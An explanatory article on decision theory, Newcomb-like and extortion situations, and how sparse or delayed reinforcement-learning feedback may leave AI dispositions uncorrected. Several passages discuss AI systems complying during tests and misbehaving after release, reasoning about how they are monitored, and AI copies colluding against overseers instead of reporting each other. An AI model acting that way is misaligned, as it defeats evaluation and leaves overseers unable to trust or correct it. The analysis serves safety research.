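# Sparse and delayed feedback on Newcomb-like and extortion situations in the training of AI systems

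## What are Newcomb-like and extortion situations, and what is the argument about feedback?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given goals and incomplete knowledge ought to choose. Its competing theories recommend the same act in nearly all everyday choices but differ on a small family of unusual ones, including Newcomb-like situations and extortion. A Newcomb-like situation is a choice whose payoff depends both on what the act causes and on a prediction of the chooser, or on a copy or close relative of the chooser. Extortion is a demand backed by a threat to do harm that the threatener would not otherwise want to do. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb-like situations since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem.

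The dispute has a practical side for artificial intelligence. People seldom meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect forecasters of their behaviour, but other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli pointed out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). AI systems learn most of their behaviour from training, and some researchers worry that training contains very few Newcomb-like and extortion situations and that the results of those situations come late or never. Feedback might then fail to correct a bad disposition before a case with very high stakes arrives.

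### Four situations

In Newcomb's problem, a person is offered a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor with a record of 99 per cent accuracy put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the person would one-box. Nothing the person does now can change what the boxes hold. People who one-box nearly always get the million, but whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

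In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one player is a copy of the other, reasoning in the same way from the same information, the two will choose alike. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this version of the game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy in the predictor's place.

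*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a one-off threat called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer holds information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The victim receives her letter. If nobody else ever learns how the victim responds, refusing cannot deter later blackmailers.

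Acausal dealing is cooperation or threats between agents who can reason about each other but cannot affect or observe each other. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, starts from the idea that the universe may be large enough to hold many civilisations that will never be in contact. Suppose that some of their members reason much as we do, and that they care about what happens here as we care about what happens there. Oesterheld argues that if we give their values some weight when we act locally, it is more likely that they give weight to ours. Neither side ever learns whether the other did so.

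### What each theory recommends

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best. In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth *p* times $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth the same plus $1,000. Since the act has no effect on *p*, a follower of CDT takes both boxes. By the same reasoning, she defects against her copy. She also pays the blackmailer, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000.

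Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one chooses the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Taking a single box indicates a 99 per cent chance of a million dollars, worth $990,000 on average, while taking both indicates an average of only $11,000. So a follower of EDT takes one box. She also cooperates with her copy, since her own cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates too. The forum entry *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes acausal cooperation in the same way, saying that by acting well towards distant agents who resemble us, we learn that they act well towards us. But a follower of EDT pays the blackmailer, because once the letter has arrived, paying is still better news than refusing.

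Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that gives the best results, taking into account every place the procedure is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, she treats the predictor's forecast as depending on her own reasoning. If that reasoning led her to take both boxes, the forecast would have been different and the opaque box would probably be empty, so she takes only one. She also cooperates with the copy. She refuses the blackmailer even after receiving the letter, because a blackmailer who predicts well does not target agents who refuse.

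Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative, applies the idea to whole policies. An agent following UDT chooses in advance the rule for acting on observations that gives the best results, and keeps to it whatever she then observes. FDT and UDT differ from CDT and EDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Followers of CDT or EDT would take both boxes even when they see the million, because doing so gains them another $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so they almost never see the million. A follower of FDT or UDT would leave the $1,000, so she nearly always finds the million.

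| Situation | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take the opaque box only | Take the opaque box only |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| One-off threat from a very reliable predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Acausal dealing with similar reasoners | No reason to cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Let V be the value of the outcome and *a* an act. A follower of EDT maximises E(V | *a*), the expected value given the news that she does *a*. A follower of CDT maximises E(V | do(*a*)), where "do" means setting the act as if from outside, so that only its effects change with it. A follower of FDT maximises E(V | do(my procedure outputs *a*)), so that every copy and every accurate forecast of the procedure changes too. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a general method for working out what depends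 on a procedure in this way.

EDT and FDT agree in three rows of the table, but they disagree in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if the house is clean and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is clean. Followers of CDT and FDT do not pay, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

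All these disagreements arise because something correlates with an act without being caused by it. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three expected values are otherwise equal, as they ordinarily are when someone chooses a train or checks a program before sending it to a customer. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, claims that cases of real disagreement are rare and can often be handled by describing the problem differently, though other writers think they are common.

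### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

An AI system's policy is the rule, fixed by its weights, that gives the probability of each act in each situation. A language model acts by producing text, which may contain a decision, a program or a command to other software. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. A grader (a person, a test program or another model) scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights, and so the policy, to make better-scored attempts more likely and worse-scored ones less likely.

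In one common version, the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming exercise and only one passes the tests. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25. The passing attempt gets an upward push of 0.75, and each failure gets a downward push of 0.25. A single push changes little, so training repeats the cycle many times. The experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* used nearly 36,000 attempts to change how Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played one narrow kind of game. It ran for 70 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step.

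Training scores only what the model did in the situations it met, but the model's policy also covers many situations it never met. A system's disposition is what it would do in a kind of situation, whether or not it ever meets one. A choice that the policy covers but that never comes up is an unreached choice, and nothing rewards or punishes it. The same weights produce behaviour in both reached and unreached choices, so training on ordinary tasks can change dispositions in other situations without any score to show whether the change was an improvement.

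### The argument

Similar worries predate today's language models. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, wrote that good test results are not enough for high confidence in a system more intelligent than people, because it may face situations its programmers never imagined, and a poor decision at a critical moment could be catastrophic. They gave the example of an evolutionary search program that was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. Running on real hardware, the program instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

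Chi Nguyen, Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld make a case much closer to the one about feedback in a funding proposal on the grant platform Manifund. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Theories of rational choice differ in their recommendations only in special cases, chiefly where someone predicts the chooser, where a copy of it is choosing too, or where someone threatens it in the expectation that it will give in.
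2. These cases are rare in training, so feedback on them is sparse.
3. When they do occur, their results often arrive after the training episode or the whole training run has ended, or never arrive. Results that do arrive in time may carry the wrong lesson.
4. Good behaviour in ordinary cases does not fix behaviour in the special ones.
5. The stakes lie in a few cases, which may come early.
6. Training may therefore leave a bad disposition uncorrected until the case in which it does great damage.

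Premise 3 combines three different problems. A deployed system that gives in to one threat may attract more threats months later, long after its training has ended. In acausal dealing, no feedback ever arrives. And even an immediate, clear score can favour an act that leaves every player worse off, as happened with Kimi K2.6, which learned to defect against copies of itself.

The reasoning behind premise 4 is that reward can't favor one system over another when both score equally. Two systems might write equally good code and give equally good advice, even though one would pay a blackmailer and the other would refuse. As long as no blackmailer appears, they receive the same rewards, so something other than reward on those tasks must determine which system the developer gets.

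Premise 5 is about timing. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld think that acausal interactions might happen while AI systems are still poor at decision theory compared with, say, persuasion or prediction. They think humanity could lose all its resources if these interactions are handled badly, even with AI that serves human aims. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes a similar point about bargaining, that an agent can gain enough power to enter a high-stakes bargain well before it is as good at bargaining as it could become.

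The Manifund proposal gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice and correct its own bad disposition. An agent that leans towards CDT and can influence its own later decision theory, or its successors', will want that theory to be CDT-like, and agents with other decision theories tend to preserve theirs in the same way. The three researchers add that this can happen even if neither the system nor the people around it ever think in terms of decision theory. A disposition to pay blackmailers is harmful even when it isn't based on an explicit theory.

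Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, had earlier named such flaws Achilles heels. The Achilles heel hypothesis is that a highly successful AI system, even a superintelligent one, can still have stable weaknesses that make it choose badly when an adversary arranges the right situation. Casper defines an Achilles heel as a weakness that design or training can introduce, that persists over time, that causes failures in niche situations, and that does no significant harm in the typical situations a system meets after release, where it "seldom or never causes failures".

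One of Casper's examples is a game with two boxes, A and B. A predictor puts minus $1 in the box it expects the player to pick and $3 in the other. If the player follows CDT, at least one box looks worth $1 or more to her whatever she believes about the prediction, so she plays. The predictor is always right, so she loses $1 in every round she is offered. Her dealings with people who cannot predict her would not reveal this problem.

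Casper was partly interested in planting such weaknesses on purpose, since a known flaw could help people contain a dangerous system. For the argument about feedback, it is enough that a flaw arises by accident and training never removes it.

### What would count as correcting a disposition

Calling a disposition "bad" assumes a standard, and experts have not agreed on one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes decades of debate between CDT and EDT without a consensus. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, the blogger jacktlab cites surveys in which 39 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31 per cent towards one-boxing. Among specialists in decision theory, the figures were 73 and 20 per cent. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that asking which theory "wins" cannot settle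 the matter, because every way of scoring the theories already favours one side.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, shows that whether an agent does better by paying a blackmailer depends on how it is scored. If a single payment of $1 would save you from ruin at a blackmailer's hands, and you will never be in such a position again, Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The person who pays does far better when only that choice is scored. But Schwarz allows that one can also ask which decision rule an engineer would build into an agent to get the most out of its whole lifetime. The engineer also counts the threats that never come because the agent is known to refuse them.

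People who train AI systems literally face the engineer's question, and it gives them a first standard for correction: the highest expected payoff over the whole policy, including the policy's influence on anyone who predicts it. By this standard, whether a blackmail victim should refuse to pay depends on how often the blackmailer errs. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time. A victim who always refuses then loses $900 on average, against $1,000 for one who always pays, so refusing is the better policy. If the error rate is above 0.1 per cent, paying is better.

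People who disagree about which act is rational can still agree about which policy to adopt. A follower of CDT would bind herself to one-box if she could do so before the predictor made her forecast, and she would pay for a binding promise to refuse blackmail. Schwarz adds that an agent need not follow FDT to refuse, since a follower of CDT would also refuse if she were so proud that she would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. So training could correct a system's disposition without changing the decision theory, if any, that it follows.

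The second standard is what the developers intended, which can conflict with the first. MacDermott and colleagues note that several AI safety proposals have AI systems police one another, in the hope that each will report the others' misconduct instead of covering it up. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the developers want the systems to defect. Copies that cooperated would earn the higher payoff but would be colluding against their overseers. The Manifund proposal raises the possibility that AI companies will deliberately train systems towards CDT to make them easier to control. Such a developer would regard cooperation between copies as a fault that training should remove.

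## How often do such situations occur in training and afterwards?

The argument about feedback assumes that training seldom puts a system in a Newcomb-like situation or exposes it to extortion. Some writers, however, believe that most decisions involving other people are Newcomb-like, and that the textbook choice without a predictor is the special case.

### The case that Newcomb-like situations are common

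We form an impression of a stranger within moments, from her face, posture and tone of voice, and we rely on it when we decide whether to hire her or share a flat with her. She cannot fully control these signals. If they carry information about what she will later do, then our treatment of her already reflects her later choices, much as the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem reflect a forecast of the player's choice.

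Suppose an interviewer gives a job worth $100,000 to every candidate who walks in looking confident. Candidates who look shy never get the job, and if they then speak boldly, the interviewer laughs at them, which is as bad for them as losing $10. Once the interview has begun, speaking timidly is never worse than speaking boldly and sometimes saves $10. But people who have resolved to speak boldly tend to look confident when they walk in, so they get the job more often than people who are going to speak timidly, who tend to look shy.

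People usually manage such situations without theory. Honour and concern for reputation lead them to keep promises they could profitably break, and others can often tell that they will. These habits may have developed through repeated dealings in small groups, but they also work in one-off meetings.

The case is stronger for software. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet copies and predictors frequently, because others can duplicate or inspect their weights. Oesterheld (2019) observed in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that successful software normally runs in many copies. At that time the copies interacted only in rigid ways that programmers had fixed, but Oesterheld expected later systems to make decisions more flexibly, which they now do. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents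 at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

Copies can also end up on opposite sides. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that different people may use copies, or near-copies, of the same software agent to act for them. They also imagine two charitable funds whose AI managers can read each other's code. Each fund has $10,000 to give, and values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. If each fund cleans up its own town, each gets 30,000 units, and if both give to the climate, each gets 40,000. But either fund would do better still by cleaning up its town while the other gave to the climate, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

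People can predict an AI system's behaviour without a copy of it or access to its code. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes human drivers who learn that self-driving cars are timid and cut in front of them. A car's journey time then depends on its known policy as well as on each manoeuvre. The paper also describes people who skip a cat video they would enjoy because they expect the recommendation system to fill their page with cats. Bell and colleagues believe that such dynamics are common when AI systems interact with other agents.

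### How accurate a prediction has to be

Weak prediction often leaves the best act unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, let V be the visible prize, H the hidden one and *p* the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who one-box and people who two-box. One-boxing is worth *p*H on the evidence, and two-boxing is worth V + (1 − *p*)H. One-boxing therefore has the higher evidential expectation when

*p* > ½ + V/(2H).

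With the usual prizes of $1,000 in the visible box and $1,000,000 in the hidden one, EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance. If the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,100,000 instead, this threshold rises to about 95 per cent. A follower of EDT would then take both boxes against a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, as a follower of CDT always does. If the visible prize is at least as large as the hidden one, one-boxing doesn't have a higher expected payoff even with a perfect predictor.

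The ratio of the two prizes matters as much as the skill of the predictor. The candidate at the interview risks $10 to gain $100,000, so even a very weak link between her manner and her later boldness favours being bold. The charitable funds need a much stronger link. A fund loses 10,000 units by giving to the climate and gains 20,000 if the other fund gives to the climate, so EDT recommends giving only if the two choose alike more than 75 per cent of the time. Acquaintances seldom predict each other that well in a one-off choice, but copies of a program in matching circumstances might.

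A predictor's accuracy is also not enough to show that a situation is Newcomb-like. Suppose a predictor looks only at people's ages and is right 60 per cent of the time, well above the 50.05 per cent threshold for one-boxing, because older people two-box more often. If you know your own age and the predictor's method, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box, and the prediction does not depend on your reasoning. CDT, EDT and FDT would therefore all recommend taking both boxes. Much human judgement of character may be like this. If people can judge someone's settled values from her face, but not the decision she is about to make, deciding differently would not have changed their impression of her.

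Even writers who stress how common Newcomb-like structure is accept limits of this kind. Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly Newcomb-like, since most of a self-driving car's surroundings, for example, respond to its actions and not to its policy. Oesterheld thinks the differences between decision theories probably don't matter in most situations, though AI may expose them more often. Both can be right if prediction is everywhere but seldom strong enough, relative to the stakes, to change which act is best.

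### Three senses of "rare"

Such situations may be rare in three senses. Transcripts may rarely contain a threat or prediction problem that a reader would recognise. Tasks that look ordinary may rarely have outcomes that depend on someone's forecast of the system or on a copy of the system. Or low-stakes versions may be frequent while high-stakes versions are rare.

| Situation | As a recognisable scenario | As a hidden structure in ordinary tasks | At high stakes |
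|---|---|---|---|
| One-off threats | Familiar from text, apparently rare in scored tasks | Hardly possible, since the victim has to learn of the threat | Rare |
| Encounters with predictors | Familiar from text, apparently rare in scored tasks | Uncommon in published training recipes, common after release | Rare |
| Games against copies | Familiar from text, apparently rare in scored tasks | Increasingly common, mostly with shared rewards | Rare |
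| Acausal dealings | Familiar from text only | Everywhere or nowhere, depending on disputed premises | Possibly a few enormous cases |

Extortion cannot go unnoticed in an ordinary task the way prediction can, because a threat influences only a victim who knows about it. But the blackmailer's choice of victim remains hidden. A system that blackmailers leave alone because they expect it to refuse has the same record as one that no blackmailer ever considered.

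A recommendation system or a self-driving car may encounter predictors all day without any sign in its inputs that someone has forecast its behaviour. But the stakes of each encounter are usually low, such as the few seconds a car loses when another driver cuts in. Frequent cases like these might reward some sensitivity to prediction, but they are very different from a single high-stakes choice.

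Acausal dealings fit the categories badly, because their frequency depends on whether the universe contains distant agents who reason as we do, which a training transcript would not show. If such agents exist, the structure is present in the vast number of tasks that affect something they value, and otherwise it is present in none.

### What training contains

In most published training recipes, a single agent carries out tasks that a program or another model can score. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model, describes a stage of reinforcement learning that covers many areas, including terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, science, safety, chat and instruction following. A few threats may turn up under safety, but the report lists no category for bargaining, extortion or games against other agents.

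Zarov and colleagues give a fuller inventory of the 147 training environments (simulated settings in which a model does tasks and receives scores) they used for Avalon-M1-Mini, a medium-sized research model. These include 48 for software, 22 for science and education, 21 for finance and 13 for recreation and games. Some of the finance tasks use backtesting, in which an agent trades against past prices, which cannot respond to its strategy. In a live market, other traders can learn the agent's habits and act on them first. Backtesting therefore lacks the Newcomb-like part of live trading.

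The same project shows how common it has become to train a model alongside copies of itself. In the multi-agent tasks, an agent acting as chief executive could hire up to eight specialists, and all of them ran on one set of weights. They differed only in their instructions and in what they had read so far. The developers set aside 80 per cent of the attempts for such teams, which produced about 90 per cent of the training text, so by either measure most of Avalon-M1-Mini's reinforcement learning involved copies.

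However, these copies received one collective reward as a team, so none could raise its own reward from the task at another's expense, as a defector can in the prisoner's dilemma. CDT and EDT can still lead to different choices in coordination problems. Bell and colleagues describe a game that pays two players 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they choose differently. A follower of CDT who expects her copy to choose *b* will also choose *b*, while a follower of EDT who is sure that they will choose alike picks *a*. Team training may contain many small cases like this, for instance when agents decide how to divide the work, but these cases don't train agents to resist exploiting a copy.

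Less is publicly known about other systems. Zhang (2026) surveys the field in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and identifies Kimi K2.5 as the clearest public example of trained coordination. Kimi K2.5 is an earlier relative of Kimi K2.6, the model that learned to defect against its copies. It can direct up to 100 subagents, agents that take on parts of a task. According to Zarov and colleagues, its developer trained only the agent in charge and kept the subagents' weights frozen. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two widely used programming tools, can also run several agents in parallel, and one Anthropic project had sixteen copies of its model Claude build a compiler together. Zhang notes that the public material on both tools describes how the agents run but not whether they are trained to coordinate.

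Zhang's collection includes research that pits agents against each other, such as self-play, where a model trains against itself, and safety training with an attacker and a defender. In self-play the opponent is a copy, and it may be rewarded for the opposite outcome. But if one side's gain is always the other's loss, they have nothing to gain by cooperating, so this also differs from the prisoner's dilemma.

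Researchers have also built Newcomb-like problems into training on a small scale. Bell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such problems were largely absent from the literature on reinforcement learning. Exceptions include the Kimi K2.6 experiment and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which presents a simple agent that faces Newcomb-like choices with a short list of possible outcomes. These are experiments on decision theory, and no public evidence suggests that they resemble the normal training of commercial models.

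Before reinforcement learning, language models are trained on huge amounts of text, including text from the public web. Recognisable scenarios are plentiful there, since philosophers and bloggers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades. But this stage of training rewards a model for predicting the next word, so an essay in favour of two-boxing is as useful as one in favour of one-boxing. The model never makes the choice itself or receives its outcome. It can therefore learn the thought experiments thoroughly without ever being rewarded for acting well in one.

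Developers disclose very little about the mix of tasks used to train the most capable commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its leading models, says that training used diverse datasets and that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes "a proprietary mix" of internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Its card for Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, adds that later training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a published statement of how the model should behave. None of these descriptions covers how often the models faced threats, predictors or copies with opposed interests. The premise that such cases are rare in the training of leading models therefore rests on smaller, more open projects and on what is known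 about the general method.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which looks for malicious instructions that the model will obey. Like a good blackmailer, GPT-Red does best by finding out what its target gives in to. But it uses trickery, such as planting instructions in a document the model will read, rather than threats of harm. This training is therefore only indirect evidence about how often models face extortion. A model could become very good at ignoring planted instructions and still give in to a credible threat.

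The other disclosure is that Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models had a significant role in supervising training, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If some of those supervisors were close relatives of Astra, its rewards depended partly on their judgement. Similarly, a model called GLM-5.2 supplied the 38,374 examples for Avalon-M1-Mini's early training and later graded the tasks that used a written marking scheme. A model and a grader with the same blind spot may miss the same mistake. But the grader reads the finished work before scoring it, so the score depends mainly on what the act causes, and the decision theories will usually agree about how to earn a high score.

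### Is testing before release an encounter with a predictor?

Developers test a model largely to predict what it will do after release. Anthropic generally tests several saved versions of a model during training and then the version it intends to release. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

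*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models testing as a game. An evaluator runs one copy of an AI system and watches whether it complies or misbehaves. If satisfied, the evaluator lets a second copy act in the real world. This is a Newcomb-like situation as defined here, because the second copy's opportunities depend on what the first one did. Such situations are easy to arrange because AI systems are software. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that people can run many copies of an AI system and erase its memory, and that a realistic enough simulation can leave the system unsure whether it is in a simulation.

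Testing separates the decision theories less often than its resemblance to Newcomb's problem suggests. Suppose that a system would gain from some forbidden act. If it cannot tell a test from real use, it may be in a test now, where misbehaving would cause the evaluator to reject it, so even causal decision theory gives it a reason to comply. If it can tell the two apart, the test shows only how it behaves in tests. Any of the theories could then recommend complying during the test and misbehaving afterwards, because the evaluator's forecast never depended on the later choice.

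A closer match to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would need an evaluator who could predict, perhaps by inspecting the system's weights, what the system would do once it knew it was free to act. Release would then correspond to the visible million, and systems that follow CDT or EDT would almost never be released. A system that follows FDT or UDT would give up the forbidden gain if it valued release more.

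Some models already reason in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor them, which OpenAI's system card discusses as "verbalised metagaming". So a system may recognise that people are trying to predict it, even in a task that doesn't mention prediction.

Testing provides coarse feedback. A developer may use the results to decide whether to release a version, train it further or hold it back, but this amounts to a handful of decisions per model, whereas reinforcement learning scores many thousands of attempts. These decisions create some selection pressure in favour of versions that pass. However, a model's readiness to pay blackmailers can affect them only if a test includes a threat or the same weakness shows up in some other way.

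## How much correction can rare or late feedback deliver?

If a training run includes a few cases involving threats, predictors, or copies with opposed interests, whether they improve the system's disposition depends on how far each case moves the weights. We can estimate this distance using the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

### The size of the expected correction

Take a situation with two possible acts, one of which earns more reward. Let *f* be the share of training episodes in which the situation comes up, an episode being one attempt at a task from the first prompt to the final score. Let *A* be the advantage of the better act, meaning its expected reward minus that of the other act, and let *q* be the probability that the current policy picks it. If θ stands for the weights, then

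expected update per episode ∝ *f* × *A* × ∂*q*/∂θ.

The last factor is the policy's sensitivity, or how much a small change in the weights would change *q*. The formula is a simple case of the policy gradient theorem. In that theorem, each situation counts in proportion to the probability that the policy visits it (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). If θ is the log odds of picking the better act, the sensitivity is *q*(1 − *q*).

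These examples assume an advantage of 1. If a type of programming exercise makes up a tenth of all episodes and the system picks the better act half the time, the expected update per episode is 0.1 (frequency) × 1 (advantage) × 0.25 (sensitivity), or 0.025. If a threat comes up once in ten million episodes and the system responds well half the time, the expected update is a million times smaller. A system that refuses only one threat in 1,000 learns even more slowly, because its sensitivity is about 0.001 instead of 0.25, which makes the update another 250 times smaller.

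### Runs that contain no relevant case

These are averages, but correction arrives only when a threat occurs. If threats occur in one episode in ten million, the chance that a run of a million episodes contains none, and so provides no correction, is (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 90 per cent.

Large runs also contain less variety than their size suggests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training the reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, but only about 208,000 different questions, because the run went through its data 1.6 times. If one question in ten million contained a threat, the chance that none of these did would be about 98 per cent.

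The Kimi K2.6 experiment included nearly 36,000 relevant attempts. If one in ten million attempts in ordinary training were relevant, matching that number would take about 360 billion attempts, or some 67,000 runs the size of R1-Zero's. However, nobody has published the real rate, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If one in 10,000 episodes contained a threat, a run of a million episodes would contain about 100 threats.

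Such rates are hard to establish by observation. Under the statistical "rule of three", an event that has not occurred in *n* independent trials could still have a rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the rate *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An engineer who reads a million training episodes and finds no threat can conclude only that threats probably make up fewer than three in a million. If copies of the system carry out a billion similar tasks after release, they could meet up to 3,000 threats.

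The same rule limits what a test can show about the disposition itself. A system that refuses 1,000 simulated blackmailers in a row may still pay three in every 1,000. The true risk can be higher, because the rule assumes that later cases come from the same source as earlier ones, and a real blackmailer may search for a threat that works.

### Groups of identical attempts

Even when a threat comes up in training, the system may never try refusing. If it refuses once in 1,000 times, a group of 16 attempts contains a refusal with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6 per cent. In the other 98.4 per cent of groups, the system pays in all 16 attempts. If those attempts all get the same score, each equals the group average and the update is zero. At a rate of one threat in ten million questions, only about one question in 630 million would let the algorithm compare paying with refusing. A group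 would need 693 attempts to have an even chance of including at least one refusal.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update size for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the widely used algorithm that DeepSeek-AI chose for R1-Zero. If *k* of *G* attempts are right and the rest are wrong, the update moves the policy away from the wrong attempts and towards the right ones with strength √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. In a group of 16, the strength is 0.5 for an even split, 0.24 for a single right attempt, and zero if all attempts are right or all are wrong. A lone refusal would therefore have almost half the effect of an even split, so the main difficulty is getting the model to produce one.

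Unanimous groups are common in ordinary training too. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. A model that learns nothing from one algebra problem can learn from the next, but a system that meets only one threat has no later one to learn from.

Engineers have several remedies for rare feedback. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, recommends graded scores instead of pass or fail. *EmoGavel* (2026), on training models to learn emotion preferences, adds the known right answer to any group of attempts that are all wrong. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) add an instruction to refuse harmful requests during training, so that the model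 produces some safe answers to learn from. They remove the instruction for testing.

All three remedies depend on the developer having thought of the situation and knowing which act is better. That is easy enough for algebra problems or requests to build a weapon, but harder for blackmail, where the better policy can depend on how often blackmailers misjudge their victims.

### Why a ruinous loss can count like a small one

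In the update formula, a large advantage *A* could make up for a low frequency. If a threat came up once in ten million episodes but its advantage was ten million times as large as that of an everyday mistake, its expected update would be as large as if it came up in every episode with ordinary stakes. But *A* is measured in the reward the algorithm receives, which may not reflect how much harm the loss would do in the world. Many tasks score 1 for success and 0 for failure. Some training systems also clip rewards, so that any reward below a set floor is raised to the floor.

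GRPO removes the scale in another way. After subtracting the group's average from each score, as usual, it divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose 15 attempts score 0 and one scores −1. The bad attempt gets an adjusted score of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. If the bad attempt scores −1,000,000 instead, the adjusted scores are the same.

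Engineers scale down extreme scores because one enormous score could otherwise outweigh everything else in the batch and destabilise training. But when a loss is both rare and huge, scaling can teach the system the opposite of what it should learn. Suppose paying a small demand usually ends the matter and scores 1, but once in 1,000 times it attracts a ruinous second demand and scores −10,000. Refusing always scores 0. Paying scores about −9 on average, so the system should refuse.

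Suppose the system pays in eight of a group's sixteen attempts and refuses in the other eight. The chance that no payment leads to ruin is 99.2 per cent, and GRPO then pushes the policy towards paying with a strength of 0.5. If one payment does lead to ruin, GRPO pushes towards refusing with a strength of only about 0.13, because the huge loss also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. On average, training makes the system more likely to pay.

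Dr. GRPO, a variant that Bay and Yearick analyse alongside the original, avoids this flaw by leaving out the division. With the scores above, its average update would favour refusing. But a short run might never include a ruinous case, and the system would then learn to pay under either algorithm.

### How people learn about rare events

People who learn about risks from experience make a similar mistake. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which showed one random outcome per press. They could press each button as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. The table shows how many in each half picked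 the gamble with the higher expected value.

| Gamble with the higher expected value | Alternative | Picked it after a description | Picked it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 with probability 0.8 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| Win 4 with probability 0.2 | Win 3 with probability 0.25 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | Lose 32 with probability 0.1 | 64% | 28% |
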